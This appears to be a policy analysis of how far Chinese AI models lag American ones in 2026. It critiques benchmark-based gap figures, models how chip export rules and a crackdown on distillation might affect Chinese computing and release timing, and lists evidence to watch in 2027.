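Estimates from 2026 put Chinese AI between about three months and a year and a half behind American AI. In the leaked minutes from May, DeepSeek put itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and aimed to narrow the gap to three to six months. In *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, Shen reports an estimate that Chinese models are only "100 days behind". After Kimi K3 came out, DW described the lag as just a few months.

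In October the research service Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3 per cent behind American ones on benchmarks, compared with 15 per cent early in the year, according to 金融界's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the figure and called it the lowest on record.

The figure seems to come from LiveBench, a set of tests on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8 per cent. But DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's 16.6, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14 per cent larger. As scores approach 100, models that differ greatly in ability can score within a few points of each other, and the percentage cannot be converted into a lag in months.

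**DeepSeek's internal estimate that the gap could grow from 3–6 months to nine was about losing distillation, not chips**, Parekh reports. Later coverage blurred the distinction. For example, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the nine-month figure in its headline alongside both export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

No source estimates how many months the loss of foreign chips would add. Moonshot's expected slowdown could, however, increase its own average lag behind the American frontier. Suppose each new Kimi model is four months behind at release. If releases are six months apart, the lag grows to ten months before the next model arrives, for an average of seven. If they are twelve months apart, it grows to sixteen, for an average of ten. The gap for China as a whole would widen less if other labs released good models in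 the meantime.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish between abilities that Chinese labs develop with their own chips, people and data, and those they derive from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation. Two models with equal scores may depend on American help to very different degrees. The current gap therefore reveals little about how large it would become if that help ended.

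### How both effects could appear over time

Suppose China gets 100 units of computing a year from its own chips and rents another 50 abroad. Without the rule, domestic output grows by 40 per cent a year and the rented amount stays the same. With the rule, China loses the rented computing, but extra investment raises domestic growth to 60 per cent a year. Under the rule, China therefore has a third less computing in the first year (100 units instead of 150) but slightly more in the third (256 instead of 246).

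If the rule raises growth only to 45 per cent, China doesn't catch up until the fifth year. If the amount it could have rented would also have grown, catching up takes even longer. The numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute depends on how much faster Chinese chip production grows because of the curbs, and how much an American lead matters in the years before China catches up.

Several developments in 2027 would help to show which effect is larger.

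| Evidence in 2027 | Suggests the curbs mainly cost labs time | Suggests they mainly strengthen Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K4 | Comes out in mid-2027 or later, held up by a lack of chips | Comes out with little delay after pre-training on Ascend |
| CXMT's HBM production | Stays at or below Epoch AI's forecast | Grows much faster than forecast |
| Ascend software | Labs adapt models only for inference | Labs publish fast training kernels that others adopt |
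| Chinese companies that can buy H200s | Return to Nvidia | Keep choosing Ascend without pressure from Beijing |

If CXMT's monthly HBM wafer starts grow steadily towards Epoch AI's forecast for 2028, they will reach about 65,000 at the end of 2027. A much higher figure would be good evidence that Chinese chipmaking was speeding up, although Chinese subsidies could also be the cause.

If Kimi K4 is late, the cause will be harder to identify, because Moonshot also faces stronger safeguards against distillation. Comparing Moonshot with Meituan would help, because Meituan already trains on Chinese chips and the November rule should affect it less. If Moonshot falls behind while Meituan keeps pace, the loss of foreign chips is the more likely cause, provided the two companies relied on distillation about equally.

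Analysts would learn little from the comparison if Moonshot kept its foreign computing. They would need to know how many licences BIS granted after the February deadline, and how much Nvidia capacity Chinese labs still rented below the threshold or through intermediaries, before drawing conclusions from Moonshot's release dates.
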